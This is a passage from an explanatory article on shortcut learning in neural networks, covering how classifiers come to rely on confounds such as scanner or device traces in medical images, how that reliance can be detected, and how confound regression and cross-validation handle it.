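Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks, the features of the largest clusters of training examples tend to have the largest λ. In a confounded dataset, these are the clusters in which the confound and the label agree, such as water birds photographed on water. In small convolutional networks, they found that the fastest-learned parts of the output depended on the background in bird pictures and on a small patch they had placed in the corner of digit images.

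### How the gradient shrinks

Being learned first would matter less if the network went on to learn everything else equally well. The usual loss for classification, *cross-entropy*, makes this harder. Let y be +1 for an ill person and −1 for a healthy one, and let f be the network's score, which is positive when the network predicts illness. The loss on one scan is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and the size of its gradient with respect to the score is

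g = 1 / (1 + e^(yf))

When the score is 0, g is 0.5, but it falls to 0.018 when the network is right and fairly confident, with yf = 4. A scan that the network already classifies correctly with this much confidence has almost no further effect on training, whatever else the image contains.

Suppose every scan in the two-scanner example contains a faint sign that indicates the illness perfectly, but the network learns the scanner so much faster that it reaches the best scanner-only rule before it gives the sign any weight. With φ = 0.6, 800 of the 1,000 scans fit the scanner rule and 200 are exceptions. The best scanner-only rule assigns a probability of 80% to its answers, so g is 0.2 for each of the 800 scans that fit and 0.8 for each of the 200 exceptions. These add up to 320, compared with 500 at the start of training, so 64% of the original gradient remains for learning the sign. For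 other values of φ, the remaining share is 1 − φ².

| φ | Scans that fit the scanner rule | Exceptions | Gradient left for the sign of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 625 | 375 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 200 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 950 | 50 | 19% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The exceptions always supply half of what is left. At φ = 0.9, that half comes from just 50 scans.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general version of this argument. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are linked in the training data, assuming a very wide network, two classes and a weak link. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a narrower case, in which features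 that appear in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones.

In a simple demonstration, also from the 2020 paper, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard methods against overfitting helped.

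### A simple feature can displace a better one

Training tends to find simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured its strength using pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. Every 0 was above a car and every 1 was above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures perfectly. Randomly replacing the photographs in the test pictures had no effect on the results, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

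The digit and the photograph always agreed in training, as in the last row of the table above, so the networks had no exceptions from which to learn about the photographs. Shah and colleagues included exceptions in a second experiment. They define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. Their dataset had one feature that needed only one piece but was right 95% of the time, and many features that needed six pieces but were always right. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it ignored all the others and reached about 95% on test data.

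Here the bias lowered accuracy even on an internal test set. But the networks scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training data, so they must have memorised many of the examples for which the simple feature predicted the wrong label.

Exceptions often fail to correct a shortcut because the model memorises them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a linear model with 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, was on a scale ten times larger and matched the label 90% of the time (φ = 0.8). The other 298 were random noise. The model classified all its training examples correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers reversed the shortcut. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed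 with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. It had used the noise to fit the exceptions in the training data.

Once a linear model classifies all its training data correctly, further training under cross-entropy moves it towards the *max-margin* solution, the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Because the shortcut has a larger scale than the true feature, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut can change the score as much as a weight of 1 on the true feature. Small weights spread over many noise features can then correct the score on the exceptions, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Together these weights are smaller than those of a rule that relies mainly on the true feature, so the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove this for cases with few exceptions (under a tenth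 of the data), a large enough difference in scale and enough noise features.

Lim and colleagues argue that margins are only part of the cause. In their analysis, features of the majority clusters can still dominate the trained model when a penalty limits the size of its scores, if the examples within each cluster vary enough.

### Availability against predictivity

In the gradient starvation paper, a feature's "strength" combines how well it predicts the label with how easily a network can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these into *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is close to utility. Availability is related to detectability, but it is about how readily a network trained for another task will use the confound, rather than whether a network trained to find the confound can do so.

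Some use of a shortcut can be statistically justified, because two imperfect clues together may predict the label better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only how much more the network relied on the shortcut. In one set of experiments, the true feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's values were 64 times larger. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones.

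In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, a standard image network also relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was the less reliable clue. Networks may use backgrounds so often partly because backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In bird pictures, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour could raise accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background.

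Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks and proved that, under their approximations, availability affects only nonlinear ones, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' results on linear models. The difference probably comes from the data. The inputs Hermann and colleagues used contained two features and no noise, so a linear model had nothing it could use to memorise exceptions, while the model of Puli and colleagues had 298 noise features. Real images are more like the second case in that they contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

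### From a partial to a perfect correlation

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) varied the correlation between the label and a shortcut added to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on clean images was 78.2% at a correlation setting of 0.5, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1.0. Chance accuracy is 10%. This setting isn't φ, because there are ten categories, but the pattern resembles the table above in that most of the accuracy is lost close to a perfect correlation.

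Networks can also abandon a shortcut partway through training. At a setting of 0.95, this depended on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. With too little, the networks kept using the shortcut, and with too much, they learned poorly. In between, they relied on the shortcut at first and later learned real features. At 1.0 they never learned the real features, because every example fit the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reaches a matching theoretical result for a small network. The network has to learn whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can determine, but a linear shortcut is also available. The shortcut competes with the true rule during training and suppresses it, and it dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

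In all of these experiments, the true feature predicted the label very well. Signs of disease are often much less reliable, so weak correlations may be less safe in medical data than they appeared in these experiments.

### Two photoacoustic devices of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested a range of correlations on medical images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The resulting images can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The team used calf images of 295 people, 153 with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries that cause leg pain when walking) and 142 healthy. One hospital in Erlangen, Germany, recorded all the images on two devices of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo.

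The devices left different traces. Device 1 had four broken sensors, which caused streaks, and electrical interference, which caused rings. In device 2, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early, which caused a different kind of streak. Water tank measurements of device 2 and two other devices also showed differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane that touches the skin.

Bender and colleagues tried to remove these traces in five steps. They realigned the early sensors, filtered out interference from the outer sensors, averaged eight successive frames, replaced the signals of broken sensors with estimates from their neighbours, and moved the skin to the same depth in every image. This visibly reduced the traces. A statistic that measures how strongly the images depend on the device, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The same statistic for the disease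 barely changed (0.045 to 0.043), which suggests that the correction removed little information about the disease. However, the corrected images still depended more on the device than on the disease.

A network trained to identify the device from the corrected images had an AUC of 1.0. Given only a square of tissue 3 millimetres wide, about 1% of the image, it still reached 0.98 with six wavelengths of light, but only 0.74 with one. The remaining traces were therefore spread throughout the image, and cropping out the areas with visible artefacts would not have hidden the device. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

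To test whether disease classifiers used these traces, the team built nine kinds of training set, with φ between device and disease ranging from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each set contained 96 people, half of them ill and half recorded on each device, so only the pairing of device and disease changed. At φ = 0.25, for example, one device contributed 30 ill and 18 healthy people and the other 18 ill and 30 healthy. For each value of φ, the team trained five networks and averaged the networks' predictions on a balanced test set of 64 people.

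Bias here is the difference between the devices in *sensitivity*, the share of ill people whom the model classifies as ill, and in *specificity*, the share of healthy people whom it classifies as healthy. Models trained at φ = 0 showed no significant difference. Bias was already evident at |φ| = 0.25 and increased with the correlation. At |φ| = 1 both differences reached their maximum, meaning the model classified everyone on one device as ill and everyone on the other as healthy.

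From the results for each device, Bender and colleagues could also calculate how a model would do on test data with any other correlation. For sensitivity, with φ now describing the test data, the formula is

sensitivity(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on device 2

A model trained at φ = −0.5 had a high AUC on test data with the same or a stronger correlation in the same direction, and its AUC fell steadily as the test correlation weakened and then reversed. The model trained on balanced data did about equally well at every test correlation.

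The experiment separates detectability from utility more cleanly than comparing different datasets would. The corrected images came from the same two devices throughout, so the device was always easy to detect, and only its usefulness for predicting the label changed. Bias appeared when the device became useful. At φ = 0, the networks still carried information about the device in their early layers, but information about the disease had overtaken it by the deeper layers. When |φ| was above 0.25, the device dominated the final layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that layers have different roles, with early layers mostly encoding the shortcut and deep layers mostly losing the true feature, though the pattern varied with the dataset and network type.

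### Why a weak correlation was enough

At φ = 0.25, the device has a utility of only about 0.05 bits, and in the worked case above, a correlation of that size reduced the gradient by just 6%. Bender and colleagues attribute the early bias to the device being trivial to recognise, unlike the disease.

For example, suppose each person has a score based on signs of disease. The scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among ill and healthy people, and separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.77. A rule that uses only this score, with one threshold for everybody, detects about 70% of ill people on either device. But in training data with φ = 0.25, 62.5% of the people on one device are ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. The rule that makes the fewest errors on this data uses a lower threshold for the first device, so it detects 84% of ill people there and only 51% on the second,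 a difference of 33 percentage points.

If the signs of disease had an AUC of 0.99, the same calculation would give 96% and 93%. Knowing the device adds little when the signs are this clear, but weak signs leave many borderline cases in which it is enough to change the decision.

Even an ideal classifier fitted to these data would be biased, so the bias at |φ| = 0.25 doesn't have to come from a defect in how networks learn. Gradient starvation and availability can add to this bias, but Bender and colleagues did not compare their networks with an ideal classifier, so how much they add is unknown. A training method that only prevented gradient starvation would leave the rest of the bias in place.

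The smallest nonzero correlation the team tested was 0.25, so that figure is not a general threshold. A correlation of that size might do little harm if the disease had clearer signs or the devices left fainter traces. In the pneumonia cohorts described earlier, |φ| never exceeded about 0.22, yet the gap between internal and external scores was large.

Correlations of this size can also arise by chance. If researchers randomly split 30 people, half of them ill, equally between two devices, |φ| will be at least 0.25 about one time in seven. With 96 people, this happens about one time in 40. Recruiting patients and healthy volunteers in separate periods is riskier, even with a single device. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and software changes over time, so recordings can differ depending on when they were made.

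The study covers one disease at one hospital, and the two devices were different versions of the same model, one with the European CE mark and one without. The networks may therefore have partly detected a difference between versions, which two devices of the same version would not show. All images went through the same reconstruction algorithm, and a different algorithm might leave weaker traces. The type of network seems to matter less, because a transformer showed the same pattern as the convolutional network in the main experiments.

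The evidence that balanced data produced a fair model is also imprecise. The test set had 16 people for each combination of device and health, so one person changes a sensitivity or specificity by about 6 percentage points, and the study could have missed a moderate difference between the devices. Balancing by leaving people out also reduces the training data, which can make predictions less reliable. The study did not measure this effect, because every training set had 96 people regardless of its φ.

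## How can reliance on a confound be detected?

A model that relies on a shortcut can score as well on an internal test set as one that relies on real signs of disease, so developers need other tests to detect shortcuts. The weakest tests examine the data, and can show that a shortcut is available but not that the model uses it. Stronger tests change the confound, or its correlation with the label, and measure how the trained model responds.

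### Is a shortcut available?

The simplest test is to train a network to predict the confound from the input. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this with 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They trained separate models to predict 20 variables: fracture, five patient traits such as age and recent falls, and 14 details of hospital procedure, such as the scanner, the technician and the urgency of the order. All 20 models did better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner and 0.78 for fracture.

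A fracture model could therefore have used the scanner, but this doesn't show that it did. A closer test checks whether the confound can be predicted from the features the disease model has learned. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* reports both tests for a cancer detector trained on American and British mammograms. A network trained on the images distinguished the two sources with an AUC of 0.954, and a simple classifier given only the cancer detector's internal features reached 0.872. The detector's features therefore contained much of the information about the country, though its final layer might not have used it.

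In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) try to locate the layers where a shortcut appears by measuring how early in the network each example's classification settles. That depth correlated with the shortcut's visual complexity and with how much the model relied on it.

Another test is to predict the label from the confound alone, which shows how well a model could perform without any sign of the disease. In the hip study, the hospital details alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, well above the image model's 0.78. The mammography team trained a network on images with the breast removed, leaving only the markers that label the view. Its AUC was 0.691 on the American images, where cancer was about twice as common in images without markers, and 0.542 on the British ones.

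When nobody has recorded the confound, researchers can hide the relevant anatomy and test whether a model still detects the disease. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blanked out a rectangle around the lungs in images from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays. A network trained and tested on the masked images detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease. The rest of the image therefore contains cues that a radiologist would not use, but the experiment does not identify them, and a network given the whole image may not rely on them.

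### What an external test can show

A drop in performance on external data, like the pneumonia detector's in Indiana, shows that the internal score does not transfer, but not why. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on the NIH's chest X-rays, the one trained on whole images had an AUC of only 0.62 for pneumonia. If cues outside the lungs were the only problem, a network trained on the lungs alone should have done better, but it reached only 0.55. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lungs-only network was tested on whole images, which it had not been trained on. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every external drop as evidence of a shortcut.

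A good external score does not rule out a shortcut either, because cues such as the COVID-19 patients' posture can carry over.

### Matched test sets

A matched test set removes the association between the confound and the label. For each of the 207 X-rays with fractures in their test data, Badgeley and colleagues selected the X-ray without a fracture that was most similar on a chosen set of variables. They then ran the same fracture model on the resulting test sets.

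| Variables used for matching | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital details | 0.52 |

The last value has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance when it could no longer use the variables. Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed that the model relied on confounds.

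The result reflects this model more than fracture detection in general. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, processed it with a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only the ten summary numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. This procedure was very likely to lose a thin fracture line and almost certain to keep information about the scanner.

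They ran the same test on an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. It also had twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai model, and a higher share of them showed a fracture (12% versus 3%). However, the Australian data contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass.

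Matching can only cover recorded variables, and it may be stricter than the model's intended use requires. A recent fall and an urgent order are reasons to suspect a fracture, so matching on them tests whether the image adds anything to what clinicians already knew. This is the right test for a tool that advises radiologists, because they know about the fall and might count the same evidence twice if the model also relied on it.

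### The mammography paradox

Like the pneumonia detector, the mammography detector had a higher AUC on pooled data than on data from either source alone. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set, but 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones.

The American test set had 102 cancers in 11,593 exams, and the British one had 590 in 1,880. When the two sets are pooled, most cancer/non-cancer pairs therefore consist of a British cancer and an American non-cancer.

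| Cancer exam | Non-cancer exam | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | American | 590 × 11,491 | 77% |
| American | American | 102 × 11,491 | 13% |
| British | British | 590 × 1,290 | 9% |
| American | British | 102 × 1,290 | 1% |

A model that gives every British exam a higher score ranks the pairs in the first row correctly without using any signs of cancer. It ranks the pairs in the last row wrongly, but that row has little weight in the pooled AUC, which is the average of the four rows' AUCs weighted by their shares. The two within-country AUCs together have only 22% of the weight.

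The study also found that the detector's AUC was 0.367 higher on British cancers and American non-cancers than on American cancers and British non-cancers. Together with the other scores, this gap implies AUCs of about 0.98 and 0.61, so the detector was not much better than chance when the country was misleading.

The supplement to the study derives the size of the effect for a simplified case. Suppose the model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, cancers score higher than non-cancers by a on average, and every British score is shifted up by m. The AUC within each country is then A = Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p₁ is the share of cancers that are British and p₀ the share of non-cancers that are British, then

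pooled AUC − A = p₁(1 − p₀)[Φ((a + m)/√2) − A] + p₀(1 − p₁)[Φ((a − m)/√2) − A]

If the model's AUC is 0.85 within each country and the shift is one standard deviation, the pooled AUC is 0.93 with the shares in this test set. The same model would score 0.82 if half the cancers and half the non-cancers were British. Balancing a pooled test set can make a model look slightly worse than it is within each group, because the shift still adds errors when the model ranks a cancer from one country against a non-cancer from the other. Balancing could also have slightly lowered the hip model's 0.52. Reporting the AUC for each group separately avoids both the overstatement and the understatement.

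The pooled score can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. When the team retrained the detector with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries, its AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but fell to 0.920 on the combined set. The AUC gap between the mixed pairings shrank from 0.367 to 0.092.

### Changing the correlation in the test set

A model that ignores the confound should perform about equally well whatever φ is in the test data, as the balanced photoacoustic model did. The mammography team similarly varied the share of British exams in the test set while keeping each country's cancer rate fixed. The original detector's AUC rose sharply with the first British exams, peaked when they made up about 30%, and then fell. If the detector had not used the country, its AUC would have followed a straight line between its two within-country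 scores.

This kind of test can find reliance that a pooled score does not reveal. The mammograms also came from two types of scanner, and pooling these did not produce a paradox. But even after a further round of training on screening exams only, the retrained detector had a higher AUC when the scanner type was a correct clue to the answer than when it was a misleading one. The difference was 0.083 for the American exams and 0.102 for the British ones.

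The main limitation is a lack of counterexamples. Only 14 of the American cancers came from the older scanner type, so the American difference is imprecise. If the confound matches the label perfectly, no counterexamples exist, and researchers have to make them.

### Editing only the confound

The most direct evidence comes from changing the confound in an input, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped side markers between X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the idea into a score. For a confound that goes with class j in training,

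spurious score = P(model predicts j after the confound is added | it did not predict j before)

In one study, researchers trained image models on data with an artificial confound, such as a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on the confound if its score was above 0.85 and as free of it if every score was below 0.1.

Rubio and colleagues apply the same principle to detectors of synthetic speech, where nobody can be sure in advance which cues matter. Their framework requires two findings before it counts a cue as a shortcut. The cue must go with the label in the training data, and the model's internal representation must carry information about the cue beyond what the genuine traces of synthesis explain. To check the data, they measured how far real and fake clips differed on eleven acoustic properties. To check the models,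 they edited the test clips and calculated the relative rise in detection cost,

δ = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

where the cost combines missed fakes and false alarms.

The edits changed the stretches without speech, the frequency content, or the loudness and noise level. Adding four seconds of silence to the start of fake clips raised one detector's cost to more than 60 times its original value. A detector trained with random trimming of the stretches without speech had a δ of 0.49, and its cost fell slightly when the researchers also added silence to real clips.

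The factor of 60 exaggerates the contrast, because the first detector's cost started at only 0.004. It rose to about 0.26 after the edit, while the other detector's rose from 0.20 to about 0.30. The second detector was also trained with added noise, echoes and simulated codecs, so trimming may not be the only reason for its stability. But real telephone codecs raised the cost of both detectors by similar proportions, which suggests that the second was not more robust in general.

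Editing test clips can show whether a detector relies on a confound only if the edit leaves the genuine signal intact. Adding silence should preserve that signal, because silence contains few traces of speech synthesis. But when Rubio and colleagues removed all frequencies below 2 kHz from both real and fake clips, every detector got much worse, including those trained with trimming. The filter probably removed evidence that a good detector should use, so the drop in performance doesn't show that the detectors relied on a shortcut.

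Edited images raise the same problem. Sourget and colleagues found that networks trained on whole chest X-rays did better when only the lungs were removed than when only the lungs remained. This suggests that the networks relied on other areas, but a lung-shaped cut-out is also unlike anything in their training data. The researchers also trained a network to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from images of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma. Yet when they slightly enlarged the visible area only in images of patients with glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0. The larger area also included some tissue around the disc, but the network was clearly sensitive to the size of the visible area.

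Generative models can make more natural edits. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that modifies chest X-rays for this purpose. It is hard to ensure that the generator changes nothing else that the classifier might use.

### Why heat maps miss diffuse confounds

Heat maps, such as the saliency maps of the COVID-19 detectors, work best when the confound occupies one part of the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on images with a small marker in one corner. In marked test images, the peak of a simple saliency map fell on the marker 96% of the time, and the peak of Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal feature maps, did so 100% of the time. Sourget and colleagues likewise saw that a network trained to detect enlarged hearts used pacemakers as well as the heart.

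Brightness has no such location. Suppose a classifier's score is c times the average brightness of an image's N pixels. The influence of each pixel is then

∂f/∂xᵢ = c/N

which is the same everywhere, so the map is uniform and gives a reader nothing to inspect. Scanner noise can be even more misleading, because it is also present inside the diseased tissue. In the photoacoustic study, a few millimetres of tissue were enough to identify the device. A map that highlights the right tissue is therefore compatible with a model that detects the device there.

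The same ambiguity arises when the confound is a property of the relevant organ. The glaucoma network's maps highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but could not show whether the network was using the disc's size. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes the general point that overlap between a map and a lesion does not measure how much the prediction depends on the lesion.

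Adebayo and colleagues tested four heat-map methods on models whose reliance they had already established with the spurious score. All four could highlight a visible tag, but they were poor at indicating reliance on a blurred background. They also produced false alarms. The team compared maps from hand X-ray models with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 when it ignored the tag. One possible reason is that some methods respond to edges in the image whatever the model has learned. *RoentMod* cites studies in which maps stayed nearly the same after researchers randomised the model's weights.

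Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a confound, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, even when the researchers had warned participants about possible confounds. The median fell to 2, a clear rejection, only among participants who had been warned and saw results from a method that tests how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen in advance, such as a striped pattern.

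*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, finding that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a confound, even an unknown one. Both results can be true, since a statistical comparison of many maps may detect differences that a person looking at a few would miss.

### Finding and naming a shortcut in sound

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) aims to make explanations useful even when the confound isn't known in advance. The method silences short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining audio in words. A text model identifies descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class, and the method keeps those produced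 by at least three of the six audio models.

The test of the method used five datasets built from real recordings. In each, one target sound always occurred with a particular context sound that appeared in no other class. Each trained classifier was then tested on target clips with and without the context sound. Each score below is the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier classified correctly.

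| Target and context | With context | Without context | Relevant description found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The dog classifier did not learn its shortcut, and the small difference between its two scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.433). A ticking clock predicted the label perfectly in the dog classifier's training data, so even a perfect correlation (φ = 1) does not prove that a model uses the confound. The ticking may have been too faint beside the barking to be useful, though the study did not test this.

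The clips with and without context are different recordings, so some may be easier to classify. The team also trained classifiers on data without the context sounds, which provides a check on this. The bird classifier trained this way scored 0.845 on windy clips and 0.762 on the others, so nearly half of the 18-point drop for birds may come from the choice of clips. For applause, the equivalent classifier scored higher on the clips without laughter, so the effect of laughter is probably larger than the table suggests.

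The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts and did not report a clock for the dog classifier. For wind, the most diffuse of the context sounds, it gave only the vague description "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify the source. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they knew which sounds to look for. For applause without laughter, the method also returned "beep" and "explosion". The beep probably came from music that the method had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was a mislabeled burst of clapping. An auditor who did not know the shortcut in advance would have had to investigate both.

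## Can a known confound be removed from the data by statistical adjustment?

If researchers know about a confound and have recorded it for everyone in the dataset, they can try to remove its effect from the data before training or from the results afterwards. In ordinary statistics, researchers usually control for a variable such as age by adding it to the regression and looking at the coefficients of the other variables. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, explain why this does not work for predictive models. Researchers judge those models by their accuracy, which does not separate one source of information from another, and adding a confound as an extra input can only help the model predict the label. An adjustment therefore has to change the features, the sample or the predictions.

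### Subtracting what the confound predicts

*Confound regression* predicts each input feature from the confound and keeps only what is left over. If X_j holds everyone's values of feature j, and C holds their values of the confound plus a column of ones, the model is

X_j = Cβ_j + ε

Least squares gives the estimate

β̂_j = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX_j

and the corrected feature is

X_j,corr = X_j − Cβ̂_j

For a two-valued confound such as the scanner, this simply means subtracting each scanner's average from the values recorded on it.

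The two-scanner example has 1,000 scans and a φ of 0.6. Suppose a feature is 0 for a healthy person on scanner B, illness adds 1 and scanner A adds 2. The feature then averages 2.8 on scanner A and 0.2 on scanner B.

| Group | People | Original value | After regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, scanner A | 400 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Healthy, scanner A | 100 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Ill, scanner B | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
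| Healthy, scanner B | 400 | 0 | −0.2 |

Before the correction, the feature was 2.2 higher on average in ill people than in healthy ones, mostly because of the scanner. Afterwards, the difference is 0.64. Illness itself adds 1, so the regression removed 36% of the real difference along with the scanner effect. In general, the fraction of the real difference that remains is 1 − φ². The regression removes some of the real difference because it attributes all of scanner A's higher average to the scanner, although part of it is due to more of A's patients being ill.

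The correction also overshoots, so ill people on scanner A now score lower than ill people on scanner B. A threshold of 0 still classifies all four groups correctly, but if the feature also contained random noise, the classifier would miss more ill people on scanner A than on B, the reverse of the original bias. Some researchers avoid overshooting by fitting the regression only on healthy people. In this example, that would give the correct scanner effect of 2 and a corrected feature of 1 for every ill person and 0 for every healthy one. This works only if the scanner changes the images of ill and healthy people in the same way.

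### Traces that regression leaves behind

Linear regression removes differences in averages and straight-line trends. A scanner can leave other traces:

- **Spread.** A feature takes the values −1 and 1 on scanner B, but −3 and 3 on scanner A. Both averages are 0, so regression changes nothing, yet any value beyond 2 in either direction must come from scanner A.
- **Interactions.** Two features are each −1 or 1 equally often on both scanners, but they always match on scanner A and never match on scanner B. Neither feature reveals the scanner alone. Their product reveals it every time.
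- **Curves.** A feature is 4 at age 20, 0 at age 40 and 4 at age 60. With equal numbers of people at each age, the best straight line is flat, so regression on age removes nothing.

A neural network can use the first two traces to identify the scanner, but a linear classifier cannot. *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) concludes that correcting each input separately is insufficient for this reason, and reports that such correction produced false positives in real and simulated data.

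In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) tested whether traces of the confounds remained after adjustment. They used brain scans from a European study of about 1,200 adolescents to predict who would misuse alcohol by age 22, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. After confound regression, they trained the same kinds of model to predict sex and site from the corrected features. Linear regression should have made this impossible, but the two non-linear models still succeeded in some cases.

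The confound can be modeled more flexibly, with curves or a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) instead of a straight line. But *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* points out that a very flexible model also fits chance patterns, so subtracting its predictions can remove real signal unrelated to the confound.

### Why the correction must not touch the test data

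Researchers usually estimate accuracy by *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, ten parts (*folds*), train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Several published studies ran the confound regression once on the whole dataset before dividing it, which is convenient.

Snoek and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, while controlling for brain size. Brain size was a strong confound. Its correlation with gender was about 0.6, and a classifier given only brain size scored about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. They expected the correction to reduce the classifier's performance, but not to below chance. However, after they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset, performance fell significantly below chance in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of grey matter.

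Suppose, in an extreme case, that the confound coincides with the label and the features are pure noise. Regressing out the confound on the whole dataset forces the average difference between the classes to exactly 0 in every feature. If the difference averages 0.1 across the nine training folds, it must be −0.9 in the tenth. The classifier learns the direction of the difference in the training folds, so it is systematically wrong on the test fold, where the direction is reversed. A weaker confound forces the features into this pattern only partly, but Snoek and colleagues found in simulations that the effect grew with the number of features and with the correlation between the confound and the label.

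The solution is to estimate the coefficients on the training folds alone and apply them to both parts:

X_train,corr = X_train − C_train β̂_train

X_test,corr = X_test − C_test β̂_train

The below-chance results then disappeared in both the real and the simulated data. Snoek and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they tested, only this foldwise regression controls for confounds appropriately. But their classifier was linear, so it could not have exploited most of the traces described above.

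### Harmonising sites with ComBat

Sites often differ in the spread of their measurements as well as in the average. *ComBat*, a method that statisticians developed for gene-expression data and neuroscientists later adopted for brain scans, corrects both. It is a form of *harmonisation*, which means adjusting data from different sites to make them comparable. For a person with diagnosis y at site s, it models each feature as

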